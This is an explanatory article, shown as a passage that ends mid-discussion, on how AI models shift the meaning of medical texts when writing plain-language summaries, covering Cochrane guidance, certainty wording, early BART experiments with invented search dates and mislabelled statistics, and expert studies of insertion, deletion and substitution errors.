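# How AI models change the meaning of medical text when they simplify it for the public

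## Plain-language medical summaries and the models that write them

A plain-language summary is a version of a medical text for readers without medical training. Until recently, people wrote all of these summaries. Now large language models (LLMs), general text models that rewrite documents on request, write many of them. An LLM composes new sentences, which can introduce claims that were not in the professional text, called the source. Meaning drift is any such change in a rewrite meant to keep the meaning.

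### Who reads them, and where

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the research on one medical question. Each review includes a plain-language summary. In *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022) describe the summary's reader as anyone who needs brief, accurate information for a healthcare decision. They allow 400 to 850 words and suggest a reading age of about 11 for a British audience. They took about five hours to write a first draft, including time spent getting to know the review.

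EU law places a similar duty on the sponsors of clinical drug trials. Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), they must normally submit a summary written for laypersons within a year of the trial's end. An annex, *Content of the summary of the results of the clinical trial*, requires the summary to describe the trial's participants, including their ages and the criteria for including or excluding them. Patient leaflets and health websites also serve the public, but Attal, Ondov and Demner-Fushman (2023) point out in *A dataset for plain language adaptation of biomedical abstracts* that such resources cannot cover every situation or keep up with new findings, and that nobody can write a summary by hand for every article a patient might look up.

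Scan reports and discharge notes, by contrast, were written mostly for other clinicians. Radiologists began to think of patients as direct readers only in the late 20th century, according to the Italian study *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*. In Italy, a national electronic record now gives patients access to their reports. In the United States, federal rules have required providers to release records without delay or charge since April 2021, according to OpenNotes, a movement for sharing clinical notes with patients. The Mayo Clinic held radiology reports back from patients for 36 hours until January 2022. After that change, the median wait among outpatients who opened a report within a day was 1.1 hours, as Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025) found in *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*.

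Many patients read their medical records online. The US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), reports that 65% of people were offered online access to their records and used it in 2024. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026), an analysis of the same year's national survey, found that 58% of patients with recent test results had seen them online before hearing from a clinician. Only 66% of those early readers said they had understood the results well or very well, while 89% of patients said that clinicians usually or always explained things clearly during visits. OpenNotes cites a large study in which more than 90% of patients reported understanding their clinical notes well, so test results may be harder to understand than notes. The figures on understanding are all self-reported.

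In *Roles of Health Literacy in Relation to Social Determinants of Health*, Bindhu, Nattam and colleagues (2024) list simplification by software as one of four remedies. They drew the list from their own experience because the 43 articles they reviewed rarely recommended anything specific. Some readers already use such software on their own. Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's chief executive, reports in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that tens of thousands of people now reach Cochrane's plain-language summaries through AI platforms, and that many never click through to the original, so they see only the model's wording.

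### Why copying sentences is not enough

Extractive models copy sentences from the source, while abstractive models write new ones. Extraction seems safer for medicine because a copied sentence cannot contain an invented finding, though it can still mislead if the model leaves out a sentence that qualified it. However, the source sentences are hard to read, and copying leaves them unchanged.

In *Automated Lay Language Summarization of Biomedical Scientific Reviews*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2020) tested the limits of extraction, which builds a summary from sentences copied out of the source. For each of 1,000 Cochrane abstracts, they assembled a near-ideal extract by picking the source sentences that shared the most wording with a plain-language version written by people. They then compared the texts using readability formulas, which estimate from word and sentence length how many years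 of schooling a text demands. On the best-known formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the extracts scored 14.9, the sources 14.7 and the human versions 13.2. A second formula also rated the extracts harder than the sources, while a third rated them level with the human versions. An extractive model without access to the human versions chose easier sentences, but they were largely the wrong ones, sharing about half as much wording with the human versions as the near-ideal extracts did.

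Guo and colleagues found that human writers drop experimental detail, explain background and jargon, turn titles into questions and break up long sentences. To do the same, a program has to write new sentences rather than select existing ones from the original text.

### How an abstractive model writes

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It uses the source and the output so far to compute the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a likely item, adds it to the output and repeats the computation. Suppose the source contains the sentence "The drug may reduce pain" and the output so far is "The drug". The word "may" should get a high probability, but "reduces" may get one too, because many sentences about drugs continue that way. If the program picks "reduces", the words that follow will fit it, and no step in the procedure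 compares the finished sentence with the source.

From 2020 to 2022, researchers mostly trained models specifically for this task, using pairs of source texts and plain-language versions written by people, called reference summaries. They started with a general model such as BART or T5, which had already learned the patterns of English from a large body of text, and adjusted it to give higher probability to each successive word of the reference summary. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this training goal rewards likely words, even though the source may not support them. Reference summaries also often contain true information that is missing from their sources, so a model trained on them learns to add information.

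Good sentence pairs were also scarce. Researchers had collected many by matching sentences from Wikipedia with similar ones from Simple English Wikipedia, but the two often differed in meaning. To get cleaner data, Attal and colleagues had experts rewrite 750 research abstracts sentence by sentence, which produced 7,643 pairs.

LLMs made such training optional. Their developers train them on far more text and then teach them to follow instructions, so a user can paste in a scan report and ask for a version that a twelve-year-old could read. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that shows this change. Across 2023 and 2024, twelve teams entered systems that ranged from small classifiers through BART and T5 to instructed LLMs such as GPT, Llama and Gemini. Already in the first year, a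 rewriting system needed a model with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to be competitive.

Ondov and colleagues write that older rule-based programs, which swapped hard words for easy ones from a list, mostly got the facts right but the grammar wrong. Neural models typically write grammatical text but get facts wrong. In 2023, the competition's raters gave full marks for fluency to 98% of the outputs they checked, so readers can no longer rely on clumsy prose to spot errors.

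Even a careful writer has many chances to shift the meaning of a medical text. Ondov and colleagues sorted the ways to handle a difficult term into five types: substituting a common word ("heart attack" for "myocardial infarction"), explaining the term, generalizing it ("lab test" for "nucleic acid amplification test"), adding a familiar example, or leaving it out. They marked 10,314 difficult terms in 400 abstracts, an average of about 26 per abstract. Their two annotators agreed only moderately on which method a human writer had used, partly because several could fit the same case.

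### The parts of a medical claim

Whether a given choice does harm depends on which part of a claim it touches. Take an invented finding:

*In adults over 65 who have fallen before, a weekly balance class probably reduces falls slightly compared with no class.*

It has the four parts of a clinical trial's question, abbreviated as PICO: a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. It also gives a direction, a size and a degree of certainty, and it asserts a cause. The table changes one part at a time.

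| Part | Original | Altered | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | adults over 65 who have fallen before | adults over 65 | The claim now covers people who have never fallen |
| Intervention | a weekly balance class | a weekly exercise class | A swimming class would now count |
| Comparator | no class | exercises at home | The class now beats a rival treatment |
| Outcome | falls | broken bones | Fewer falls need not mean fewer fractures |
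| Direction | reduces | increases | A benefit becomes a harm |
| Size | slightly | greatly | A modest gain becomes a major one |
| Certainty | probably reduces | reduces | A likely effect becomes an established one |
| Kind of claim | a class reduces falls | people who attend a class fall less | A cause becomes an association |

The change in the last row is more harmful in reverse, when a summary turns an association into a cause. People who sign up for a balance class may already be steadier on their feet, so a source that reports only fewer falls among them has not shown that the class works. A summary that says "the class prevents falls" adds a causal claim that the source did not make. A study's aim can also be turned into a finding. "We examined whether a balance class reduces falls" contains no result, but deleting "we examined whether" makes it look like one.

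The size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence are easy to confuse because each is often expressed by a single small word. Pitcher and colleagues separate them in a grid, with effect sizes down one side and levels of certainty across the top. The levels come from GRADE, a standard system for rating medical evidence. For a moderate effect, the wording is "reduces" if the evidence is high-certainty, "probably reduces" if it is moderate-certainty and "may reduce" if it is low-certainty. "Slightly" is added if the effect is small but still matters. The invented claim therefore reports a small effect based on moderate-certainty evidence, and dropping either "probably" or "slightly" would move it to another cell. Pitcher and colleagues concede that people interpret "probably" and "may" differently, and that "may" has at least three possible translations in French.

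The grid's distinction between finding no difference and not having enough evidence to tell deserves special care. Two trials of the balance class might both report "no significant difference" for different reasons. In one, with thousands of people, the two groups fall almost equally often, and the statistics rule out anything but a trivial effect. The other has only thirty people, and its results are compatible with the class halving falls or doubling them. In Cochrane's wording, the first result could become "makes little to no difference" and the second "we do not know". Only the first gives someone a reason to skip the class, so a summary that turns the second into "the class does not help" reports something the trial did not find.

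### Faithfulness, factuality and useful additions

All of these changes are failures of faithfulness, which is the agreement of an output with its source. Factuality is agreement with what is true, whether or not the source contains it. A summary that repeats a misprinted number from a review is faithful but false. If the summary of the balance-class study adds that falls are a common cause of injury in old age, that addition is true but, strictly speaking, unfaithful.

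Maynez and colleagues studied news summaries. In one of their examples, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article never gave the year. They argued for accepting such additions when they are factual and improve the summary, and noted that a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience. They had reason to insist on accuracy, since over 90% of the additions from the models they tested were wrong. Those models are long out of date, but additions still need to be checked.

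The case for adding explanations is stronger in medicine, because a reader who does not know what a duodenum is cannot understand a sentence about one. Guo and colleagues give the example of a review of hepatitis C treatment. The abstract began with illness, death and standard drugs, while the human writer first explained how the virus spreads and that the chronic infection is benign for most patients. The experts in Attal and colleagues' study left out statistics and irrelevant sentences, but their versions still averaged 244 words, compared with 240 for the abstracts.

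A flat ban on new information would therefore defeat the purpose, though Cochrane's guidance comes close to one. Pitcher and colleagues tell writers to explain the condition and every technical term, but also to add nothing new. These instructions conflict if taken literally. The sensible reading is that findings must come from the review while background may come from elsewhere. Pitcher and colleagues themselves refer writers to health service and patient organisation websites for definitions.

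That reading calls for two different checks. A reviewer can test a reported finding against the source, but checking an added definition often requires a textbook or an expert because the source doesn't contain the needed information. In 2023, Ondov and colleagues kept the two checks separate. Their raters compared the statements in each output with the abstract, not with medical consensus, and scored the accuracy of substituted and explained terms on a separate scale. In 2024 they merged the scales to simplify the work, so a single accuracy score no longer shows which kind of error a system made.

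The scores that software can easily compute measure neither. A readability score depends on the length of words and sentences, regardless of what they claim. The other common measure, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference summary. It gives lower scores to acceptable differences in wording. When two of Attal and colleagues' experts rewrote the same abstract, their versions had only about half their words in common. ROUGE can also miss serious changes in meaning. If "probably" is deleted from the invented claim, or "reduces" is changed to "increases", 19 of the claim's 20 words still match.

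## The Doppler ultrasound sentence and other early outputs

The first researchers to train models on Cochrane's summaries printed some of the outputs beside the source texts, so anyone can check what changed. Newer models write far better, but it is easier to trace why the meaning changed in these early systems because the researchers described exactly what the models were trained on and what the training rewarded.

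Guo and colleagues collected 7,805 Cochrane abstracts, each with its plain-language summary. The abstracts averaged 714 words and the summaries 371. After discarding unusually long and short texts, they trained their models on 5,195 pairs and tested them on another 1,000.

The researchers built four versions of BART. They trained the basic version directly on the Cochrane pairs. Before training on those pairs, the second version was trained on about 287,000 news articles with summaries, and the third on 300,000 biomedical abstracts, which the researchers scrambled so that the model could learn to restore them. The fourth version had both kinds of extra training before the Cochrane pairs.

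### One sentence in four versions

Guo and colleagues take one example from the abstract of Cochrane's *Doppler ultrasound of fetal vessels in pregnancies at increased risk of complications*, a review of 19 trials. Doppler ultrasound is a scan that measures how blood moves. The abstract's first sentence links abnormal blood flow in the fetus to a poor prognosis. Guo and colleagues set that sentence beside the expert's version and the corresponding text from two of their models, in a table that splits all four into parts.

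| Part | Source | Expert version | Model with news and biomedical training | Model with biomedical training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | none | none | none | The aim of the review was to find out if |
| Blood flow | Abnormal blood flow patterns in fetal circulation | changes in the pattern of blood flow through the baby's circulation | Abnormal blood flow patterns in the blood vessels of the unborn baby | not mentioned |
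| The scan | detected by Doppler ultrasound | Doppler ultrasound detects | not mentioned | using Doppler ultrasonography … during pregnancy |
| Link | may indicate | These changes may identify | may indicate | can improve |
| Outcome | poor fetal prognosis | babies who have problems | poor outcomes for the baby | outcomes for babies |

The model with both kinds of extra training stayed close to the source. It kept the hedge and the link between blood flow and prognosis, and it put "fetal circulation" into everyday words. It left out the scan, so readers don't learn how anyone would detect the abnormal flow.

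The model with only biomedical training dropped blood flow, the subject of the source sentence, and turned the statement into a question. It described the scan as a measure that might help, not as a way of detecting problems, and replaced the poor prognosis with a possible improvement.

A scan can identify babies in danger without helping them, for instance if doctors have no useful response or if false alarms lead to needless early deliveries. The reviewers warn about such false alarms in the abstract's next sentence. To find out whether scanning helps, they needed trials that compared pregnancies with and without it. In 16 such trials, 1.2% of babies died around the time of birth with Doppler and 1.7% without.

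The model's sentence is still a fair description of the review. The abstract has a separate objectives section, and the reviewers did set out to assess the effects of the scan on care and on babies. The model rewrote whole abstracts rather than single sentences, so it may have paraphrased the objective and skipped the sentence about blood flow, which would be a deletion. Guo and colleagues treated the output as a rewrite of the blood flow sentence and concluded that the model had changed its meaning, making the error a substitution. In both cases, readers of the printed text no longer learn that abnormal flow may be a bad sign.

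The output also mentions only "pregnancy", while the objective covers high-risk pregnancies. This matters because *Fetal and umbilical Doppler ultrasound in normal pregnancy* (Alfirevic, Stampalija and Medley, 2015) found no conclusive evidence that routine scans benefit mother or baby in low-risk or unselected pregnancies. A reader with a normal pregnancy could assume that the findings for high-risk pregnancies apply to her.

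The expert's version also changed the claim. "Prognosis" refers to what may happen to a baby, whereas "babies who have problems" describes babies who are already in trouble. The expert also replaced "abnormal" patterns with "changes", which need not be abnormal. This does little harm in context, because the preceding sentences of the summary are about babies who grow poorly. But the models were supposed to imitate this text, and a model that trains on thousands of such pairs gets no signal that separates an acceptable shift in meaning from a harmful one.

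The same set of examples includes a case of certainty inflation, this time from the model that had handled the Doppler sentence well. The abstract of a review of probiotics reports an analysis that "suggests" a 60% lower risk of a type of diarrhoea that can follow antibiotics. The expert kept "suggest" and added "on average", but the model wrote "We found that probiotics reduce the risk". It kept the moderate rating of the evidence only as the code "GRADE = moderate" inside a bracket full of numbers, where few lay readers would recognise it as a hedge. The model that had failed on the Doppler sentence kept "suggests" because it copied the probiotics passage almost word for word.

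In another example, a title compares removing a bowel tumour with leaving it in place. The model that had only biomedical training left out the second option, so its title was about removal alone.

These fragments are not enough to show which model changed the meaning more, or how often either did. Guo and colleagues chose them to illustrate kinds of rewriting, such as explaining jargon or splitting up sentences, and printed only parts of longer texts. The fragments also don't show that the extra training on news preserved the meaning of the Doppler sentence, since one success and one failure could easily be chance.

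### Good scores for the wrong claim

The scores did not reveal the problem. The model that lost the Doppler claim averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.30 across the test abstracts, the best of the four BART versions and close to the experts' 13.23. It scored 49.97 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The version with both kinds of extra training scored 50.24, but each figure has a margin of about half a point either way, so the gap is negligible. Neither score compares the output with its source, and one bad sentence would hardly change an average over 1,000 abstracts.

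The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses only three counts:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Doppler sentence in the source has 16 words and about 33 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 33 ÷ 16 − 15.59 = 15.0, roughly the third year of university. Replacing "may indicate" with "means" leaves 15 words and about 30 syllables, which lowers the grade to 13.9. The sentence now scores as more than a year easier to read, but it presents a possible sign as a certain one.

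The same formula gives the expert version a score of about 9.1, the faithful model output 9.8 and the altered output 14.7. The last score is high mostly because of the word "ultrasonography" and the bracketed explanation of it, rather than the wrong claim. With "ultrasound" and no bracket, the altered sentence scores about 10.5 and still makes the same wrong claim.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula was not designed to evaluate text simplification. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, trace it to a 1975 study that tested how well 531 Navy personnel understood 18 passages from training manuals. Because people had written the passages, the researchers could assume that the sentences made sense. Tanprasert and Kauchak took the output of a program that simplifies news and inserted full stops at random places in 10% of its sentences. The average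 grade improved from 5.0 to 4.5. With full stops inserted in every sentence, it fell to 1.4.

The score does not even track ease of reading well. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the formula researchers in the field use most, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Undefined abbreviations improve its score because they are short, and long words worsen it even when the text explains them. Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using it for plain-language summaries. Language models' ratings were closer to people's, with a correlation of up to 0.56, but a better measure of readability would still not test whether a clear sentence is true to its source.

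Guo and colleagues knew that such scores were not enough, so they also recruited eight lay raters with an average age of 23.5 and no medical training. The raters compared summaries of two abstracts with the originals, without knowing whether an expert or a model had written each summary. They gave the model's summaries 4.5 and 4.0 out of 5 for the correctness of key information, and the experts' summaries 3.5 and 4.0. The model's summaries scored a full point higher for keeping the important information in both abstracts, though they were slightly harder to understand.

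This is weak evidence of accuracy. The questionnaire covered only two abstracts, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it had no formal validation. Lay raters also had to judge correctness against a professional text that they may not have understood. A summary that copies much of its source will look complete and correct to such a reader, while an expert's free rewrite may seem to have gaps. The test included only the model with both kinds of extra training, so no rater saw output from the one that lost the Doppler claim.

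### A penalty on jargon

Copying was common in these early systems. For *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (2021), Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues collected 4,459 Cochrane abstracts paired with human-written summaries and trained BART on 3,568 of the pairs. About 79% of the four-word sequences in the model's output came straight from the abstract, compared with 14% in the human summaries. The model mostly deleted material and left the rest in technical language.

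To get plainer words, they adapted unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) developed in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to make generated text less repetitive. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the next word in the reference summary, while unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of words on a list. The penalty for a listed word with probability p is −log(1 − p). This is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1, so training pushes hardest against the listed words the model is most likely to write.

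Devaraj and colleagues needed a list of jargon. They trained a simple classifier to tell abstracts from plain-language summaries by how often each word or symbol occurs, and it was right 92.7% of the time. Every item that pointed towards an abstract went on the list, with a weight w that grew with the strength of the signal. Their penalty was:

penalty = − Σ w × log(1 − p)

The sum covers each position in the reference summary where the model's top choice for the next word is on the list. The researchers multiplied this sum by 100 and added it to the ordinary training objective.

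The items with the strongest signal were mostly numbers and statistical terms, including "0", the percent sign, "95", "CI" (confidence interval), "significant" and "bias". Under the weighting formula, the penalty for "0" was about seven times the penalty for "bias". A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data, and statements about bias help readers judge how far to trust the studies. The penalty therefore discouraged some of the words that express a finding's uncertainty, without supplying plain replacements.

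The method worked by the usual scores. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 13.4 to 12.0, below the human summaries' 13.1. The average output shrank from 228 words and word fragments to 164, and the outputs copied fewer of the abstracts' four-word sequences (49%).

Devaraj and colleagues print in full one abstract about two ways of screening for cervical cancer, along with the models' outputs. The HPV test checks for the virus that causes most cases, while cytology, the Pap test, checks for abnormal cells. A test's sensitivity is the share of women with precancerous changes whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of women without them whom it correctly clears. The model without the penalty copied a list of percentages from the abstract but mislabeled it.

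| Test | Sensitivity in the source | Specificity in the source | "Sensitivity" in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV test | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Conventional cytology | 62.5% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Liquid-based cytology | 72.9% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

The two lists follow each other in the abstract and both begin with 89.9%, so the model probably switched from one to the other by mistake at that number. This makes a test that misses more than a third of the women with precancerous changes appear to miss about 3%. The same output later states correctly that HPV tests are less likely to miss cases, which contradicts its own figures. Every number in the list came from the source, so copying numbers did not always prevent errors.

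The model with the penalty left out the percentages and wrote that the HPV tests "were more accurate" than conventional cytology. In the source, they detect more of the women who have precancerous changes but also give more false positives among those who do not. "More accurate" omits this trade-off, although a later sentence in the output mentions unnecessary referrals. In that sentence, cytology's missed cases appear to be the reason why HPV tests lead to unnecessary referrals, because the model kept an explanation from the abstract but dropped what it explained. In the abstract, cytology's higher risk of false negatives is the reason why a negative HPV result is more reassuring. The model also left out the abstract's statement that many studies had a low risk of bias.

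Leaving out statistics is not an error in itself, since Cochrane's *Standards for the reporting of Plain Language Summaries* (2013) make numbers optional. The human summary of the same review used counts of women to explain both sides of the HPV test's trade-off in words that most adults can follow. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 20 have precancerous changes. The test finds 18 of them, but it also wrongly identifies 99 healthy women as having a lesion.

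The outputs in this example also depended partly on chance, because the program drew each word at random from the most likely candidates. Another run on the same abstract might have kept the right percentages or introduced a different mistake. Devaraj and colleagues read the outputs for a random sample of 40 abstracts, which is better evidence than a few chosen fragments. They found invented information, repetition and misspellings, mostly in the names of drugs and diseases, but did not report how often these errors occurred.

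### The invented date

The most common fabrication in the outputs was a date. Every version of the model produced sentences that began "The evidence is current to", followed by a month and year that appeared nowhere in the model's input.

This phrase comes from Cochrane's own rules. The 2013 standards require each summary to give the date up to which the reviewers had searched for studies, and they include almost exactly this sentence as an example. Writers are supposed to take the date from the abstract's section on search methods. Devaraj and colleagues had cut that section, keeping each abstract only from its main results onward, because from that point the abstracts and the plain summaries had roughly the same content. The summaries therefore still gave search dates that were missing from the matching abstracts.

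During training, many of the reference summaries therefore contained a date that was not in the model's input. Since training rewards matching the reference, the model learned to write the sentence anyway and fill in a plausible month and year. The fault came from how the researchers paired the texts, not from a mistake by the human writers.

One of the printed examples can be checked. The output dates the evidence to February 2016 and describes seven studies with 1,839 participants that compared treatment at home and in hospital. Those numbers match Cochrane's *Home versus in-patient treatment for deep vein blood clots*, but the main register for that review was last searched in March 2017, 13 months after the date in the output. The plain-language summary on Cochrane's page gives no search date, so the model was following the general pattern of its training data rather than the reference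 for this review.

The output has another, less obvious error. The trials enrolled people with deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg, but the model wrote "venous thromboembolism", a broader term that also covers clots in the lungs, which can be fatal. A patient with a lung clot might conclude that the trials had tested home treatment for lung clots.

Imitation can also produce useful additions. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model added an explanation that a randomised controlled trial puts people into treatment groups at random. They think the model learned this from similar summaries. The definition is harmless because, unlike a search date, it is the same in every review. The opening of the altered Doppler sentence, "The aim of the review was", may also come from imitation, since Cochrane's summaries often use a question about the review's aim as a heading.

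The model may have begun learning to add unsupported details before it saw any medical text. Devaraj and colleagues started from a version of BART already trained on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries from models trained on XSum. Both the news pairs and the Cochrane pairs rewarded the model for producing details that were not in the source, but nobody has separated their effects.

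### When simplicity is the goal

Training a model to use simpler words can also change the meaning of the text. A penalty on numbers and technical terms makes other words more probable, but it doesn't require those words to mean the same thing. Devaraj and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty gave shorter and more readable summaries, but they were less complete and more likely to contain invented statements. At ten times the strength they finally chose, the summaries began to lose coherence.

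Flores, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Text Simplification*, extended the idea using the same Cochrane pairs. They penalised words directly by their Flesch-Kincaid score, and tried a second penalty on names, dates and other specific items that appeared in neither the source nor the reference. Separately, they changed how the program chose words while writing, so that it favoured candidate texts that were readable and consistent with the source. They then used GPT-4, an LLM, to check 50 summaries from each system for factual inconsistencies.

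| System | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Summaries with an inconsistency, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| BART without a penalty | 12.2 | 10 |
| BART with Devaraj and colleagues' penalty | 11.0 | 15 |
| Readability penalty alone | 8.7 | 41 |
| Readability penalty and penalty on unsupported items | 8.0 | 27 |
| Guided word choice alone | 8.6 | 20 |
| Both penalties and guided word choice | 7.5 | 38 |

The readability penalty alone lowered the reading grade level by more than three years and quadrupled the number of faulty summaries. But the number of errors depended largely on whether the system also discouraged unsupported content, not just on how simple the text was. Adding the penalty on unsupported items made the text slightly simpler and cut the faulty summaries from 41 to 27. Guided word choice reached a similar grade level with 20 faulty summaries.

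Flores and colleagues point out that the older models had fewer inconsistencies partly because they copied so much from the source. More than half of plain BART's four-word sequences were copies, compared with 16% for the system with both penalties. The low error count at the top of the table is therefore weak evidence of BART's ability to rewrite.

The counts also depend on GPT-4's judgement, which Flores and colleagues considered very strict. Their example of a minor fault is a summary that mentions "self-treatments" with Chinese herbal prescriptions where the source has "self concocted" prescriptions. This fault looks more serious to me, because the source seems to describe mixtures that the researchers or doctors prepared themselves, while the summary suggests that patients were treating themselves.

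One of their printed outputs shows several kinds of drift in a single paragraph. The source covers 38 studies of asthma education for children who had come to an emergency department, and for their carers. For quality of life, symptoms and lung function, it reports very few data and "no statistically significant difference". The output keeps the remark about scarce data but then states that "there was no difference", which turns a lack of evidence into a finding that education has no effect on these outcomes. The output also says the studies looked at long-term effects, although the source lists the long-term effect on these outcomes as uncertain. Like the altered Doppler sentence, the output begins by stating an aim, but this time the aim was not in the input.

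Flores and colleagues also had GPT-4 simplify the text, with only a short instruction and no training on the Cochrane pairs. Raters found its version easier to read than plain BART's in 93% of 30 examples, though they often disagreed with one another. An instructed LLM has not been trained to reproduce Cochrane's summaries from shortened abstracts, so nothing in particular would lead it to invent a search date. The user's request and earlier training on what people prefer to read still push it towards simplicity. Flores and colleagues attributed GPT-4's success mainly to that preference training and to its tendency to leave out minor details. They did not check its summaries for inconsistencies, so their results do not show whether the missing details were minor to a patient.

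## Expert comparison of summaries with their sources

To find out how often models change the meaning of a text, people have to compare a sample of outputs with their sources and judge each one by the same rules. The resulting counts depend heavily on those rules.

### Insertion, deletion and substitution

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted changes into three types, which they illustrated with invented examples. An insertion adds information that is not in the source, as when a trip becomes "a trip to Alaska". A deletion leaves information out, as when "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it". A substitution puts different information in its place, as when a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 of each.

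Raters graded each pair of texts separately for each kind of change, because one sentence can contain all of them. A grade of 0 meant no change or a trivial one, 1 meant a real change that left the main idea intact, and 2 meant the main idea was lost. Raters labeled gibberish separately. They counted changes even when they were not errors, so a correct explanation of a technical word could count as an insertion.

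The main counts come from encyclopedia and news text, not medical text. Devaraj and colleagues studied two collections of sentence pairs that researchers often use to train simplification models. Wikilarge matches sentences from English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia. Newsela contains news articles that professional editors rewrote at four reading levels, and the study used the simplest level. Three crowd workers who had passed a short qualifying test graded each pair, and the study used the majority grade. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the workers scored 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and only 0.20 for substitutions, possibly because substitutions were rare.

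### Errors in the human-written references

The raters began with the references. The table gives the share of test pairs with each kind of change.

| Change | Wikilarge, main idea kept | Wikilarge, main idea lost | Newsela, main idea kept | Newsela, main idea lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 6.3% | 0.3% | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| Deletion | 18.0% | 3.5% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| Substitution | 6.7% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

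In 42.9% of the Newsela pairs, a deletion had removed the main idea. Readers of the news articles probably lost less than that figure suggests, because the editors rewrote whole articles and information missing from one sentence may appear in the next. But a model trained on separate sentence pairs learns from these deletions without the next sentence as context.

Serious deletions took two common forms. Sometimes the editor dropped the main statement and kept a side remark. In one pair, a company's creative director warns that nobody knows what a thing costs until they know how it is made, but the simple version keeps only the remark that the company has projects in China and Asia. In other pairs, losing a few words changed the scope of the sentence. A Wikilarge example gives permission to add cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document, and without that phrase the permission seems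 to cover the original too. Similarly, a medical sentence that loses "who have fallen before" can seem to apply to more people than it should.

Devaraj and colleagues then graded five models' simplifications of sentences from the same collections. The models deleted more from Newsela sentences than from Wikipedia sentences, as the human writers had, so they had probably learned to do this from their training data. Substitutions followed a different pattern, shown in the next table, which counts the milder and more serious ones together.

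| Text | Wikilarge | Newsela |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| Dress | 9.0% | 22.4% |
| EditNTS | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| ControlTS | 16.8% | not graded |
| Access | 26.8% | not graded |
| T5 | 1.6% | 5.9% |

Four of the five models substituted information more often than the human writers did, and Devaraj and colleagues concluded that the models themselves were probably the cause. T5, however, made fewer substitutions than the human writers on Wikipedia text and slightly more on news, and none of its substitutions destroyed the main idea. Its broad general training also makes T5 the closest of the five to the models people use for medical text today, so the conclusion is better supported for the older designs than for T5's successors.

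T5's weakness was adding information, which it did in 16.6% of the Newsela sentences, compared with 3.4% for EditNTS and none for Dress. The human editors, however, had added information to 31.3%.

### Ten medical summaries

In an appendix, Devaraj and colleagues applied the same grades to medical text. They took ten random outputs from the BART model that three of them had helped to develop the year before, using Cochrane abstracts and summaries. A co-author, who was a final-year linguistics student, compared the outputs with the original paragraphs.

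| Change | None or trivial | Main idea kept | Main idea lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Deletion | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Substitution | 8 | 1 | 1 |

All ten outputs left out something important, and three lost the main idea in at least one way. Ten outputs are too few to estimate a rate, and a linguist could miss errors that a doctor would notice. In one example, the source describes two trials of a nerve growth treatment in 1,300 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The output keeps the number of patients and the name of the treatment but drops the disease from the sentence.

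Another source reports "no difference in operating time or perioperative complication rates". The output says there was not enough evidence to determine whether an important difference existed. The source sentence does not say that the evidence was insufficient, though a sceptical reader might prefer the new wording because it sounds careful. The more familiar mistake is the reverse, turning a lack of evidence into a finding of no effect. Cochrane's summaries often use phrases about insufficient evidence, so the model may have used a stock sentence.

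Devaraj and colleagues list this example as an insertion in the body of their paper and as a substitution in the appendix. Either label is defensible because the output removes a finding and adds a judgement about the evidence. The total number of damaged summaries is therefore more reliable than the counts for each type of error.

### Trial summaries, rated part by part

The three labels also don't show which part of a medical claim has changed. Omitting a disease and omitting a dose both count as deletions, but they mislead different readers. In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead had experts rate each part of a trial's question: the population, intervention, comparator and outcome.

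According to Joseph and colleagues, Shaib and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 rarely introduced outright errors when it simplified trial abstracts. Joseph's team looked more closely and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

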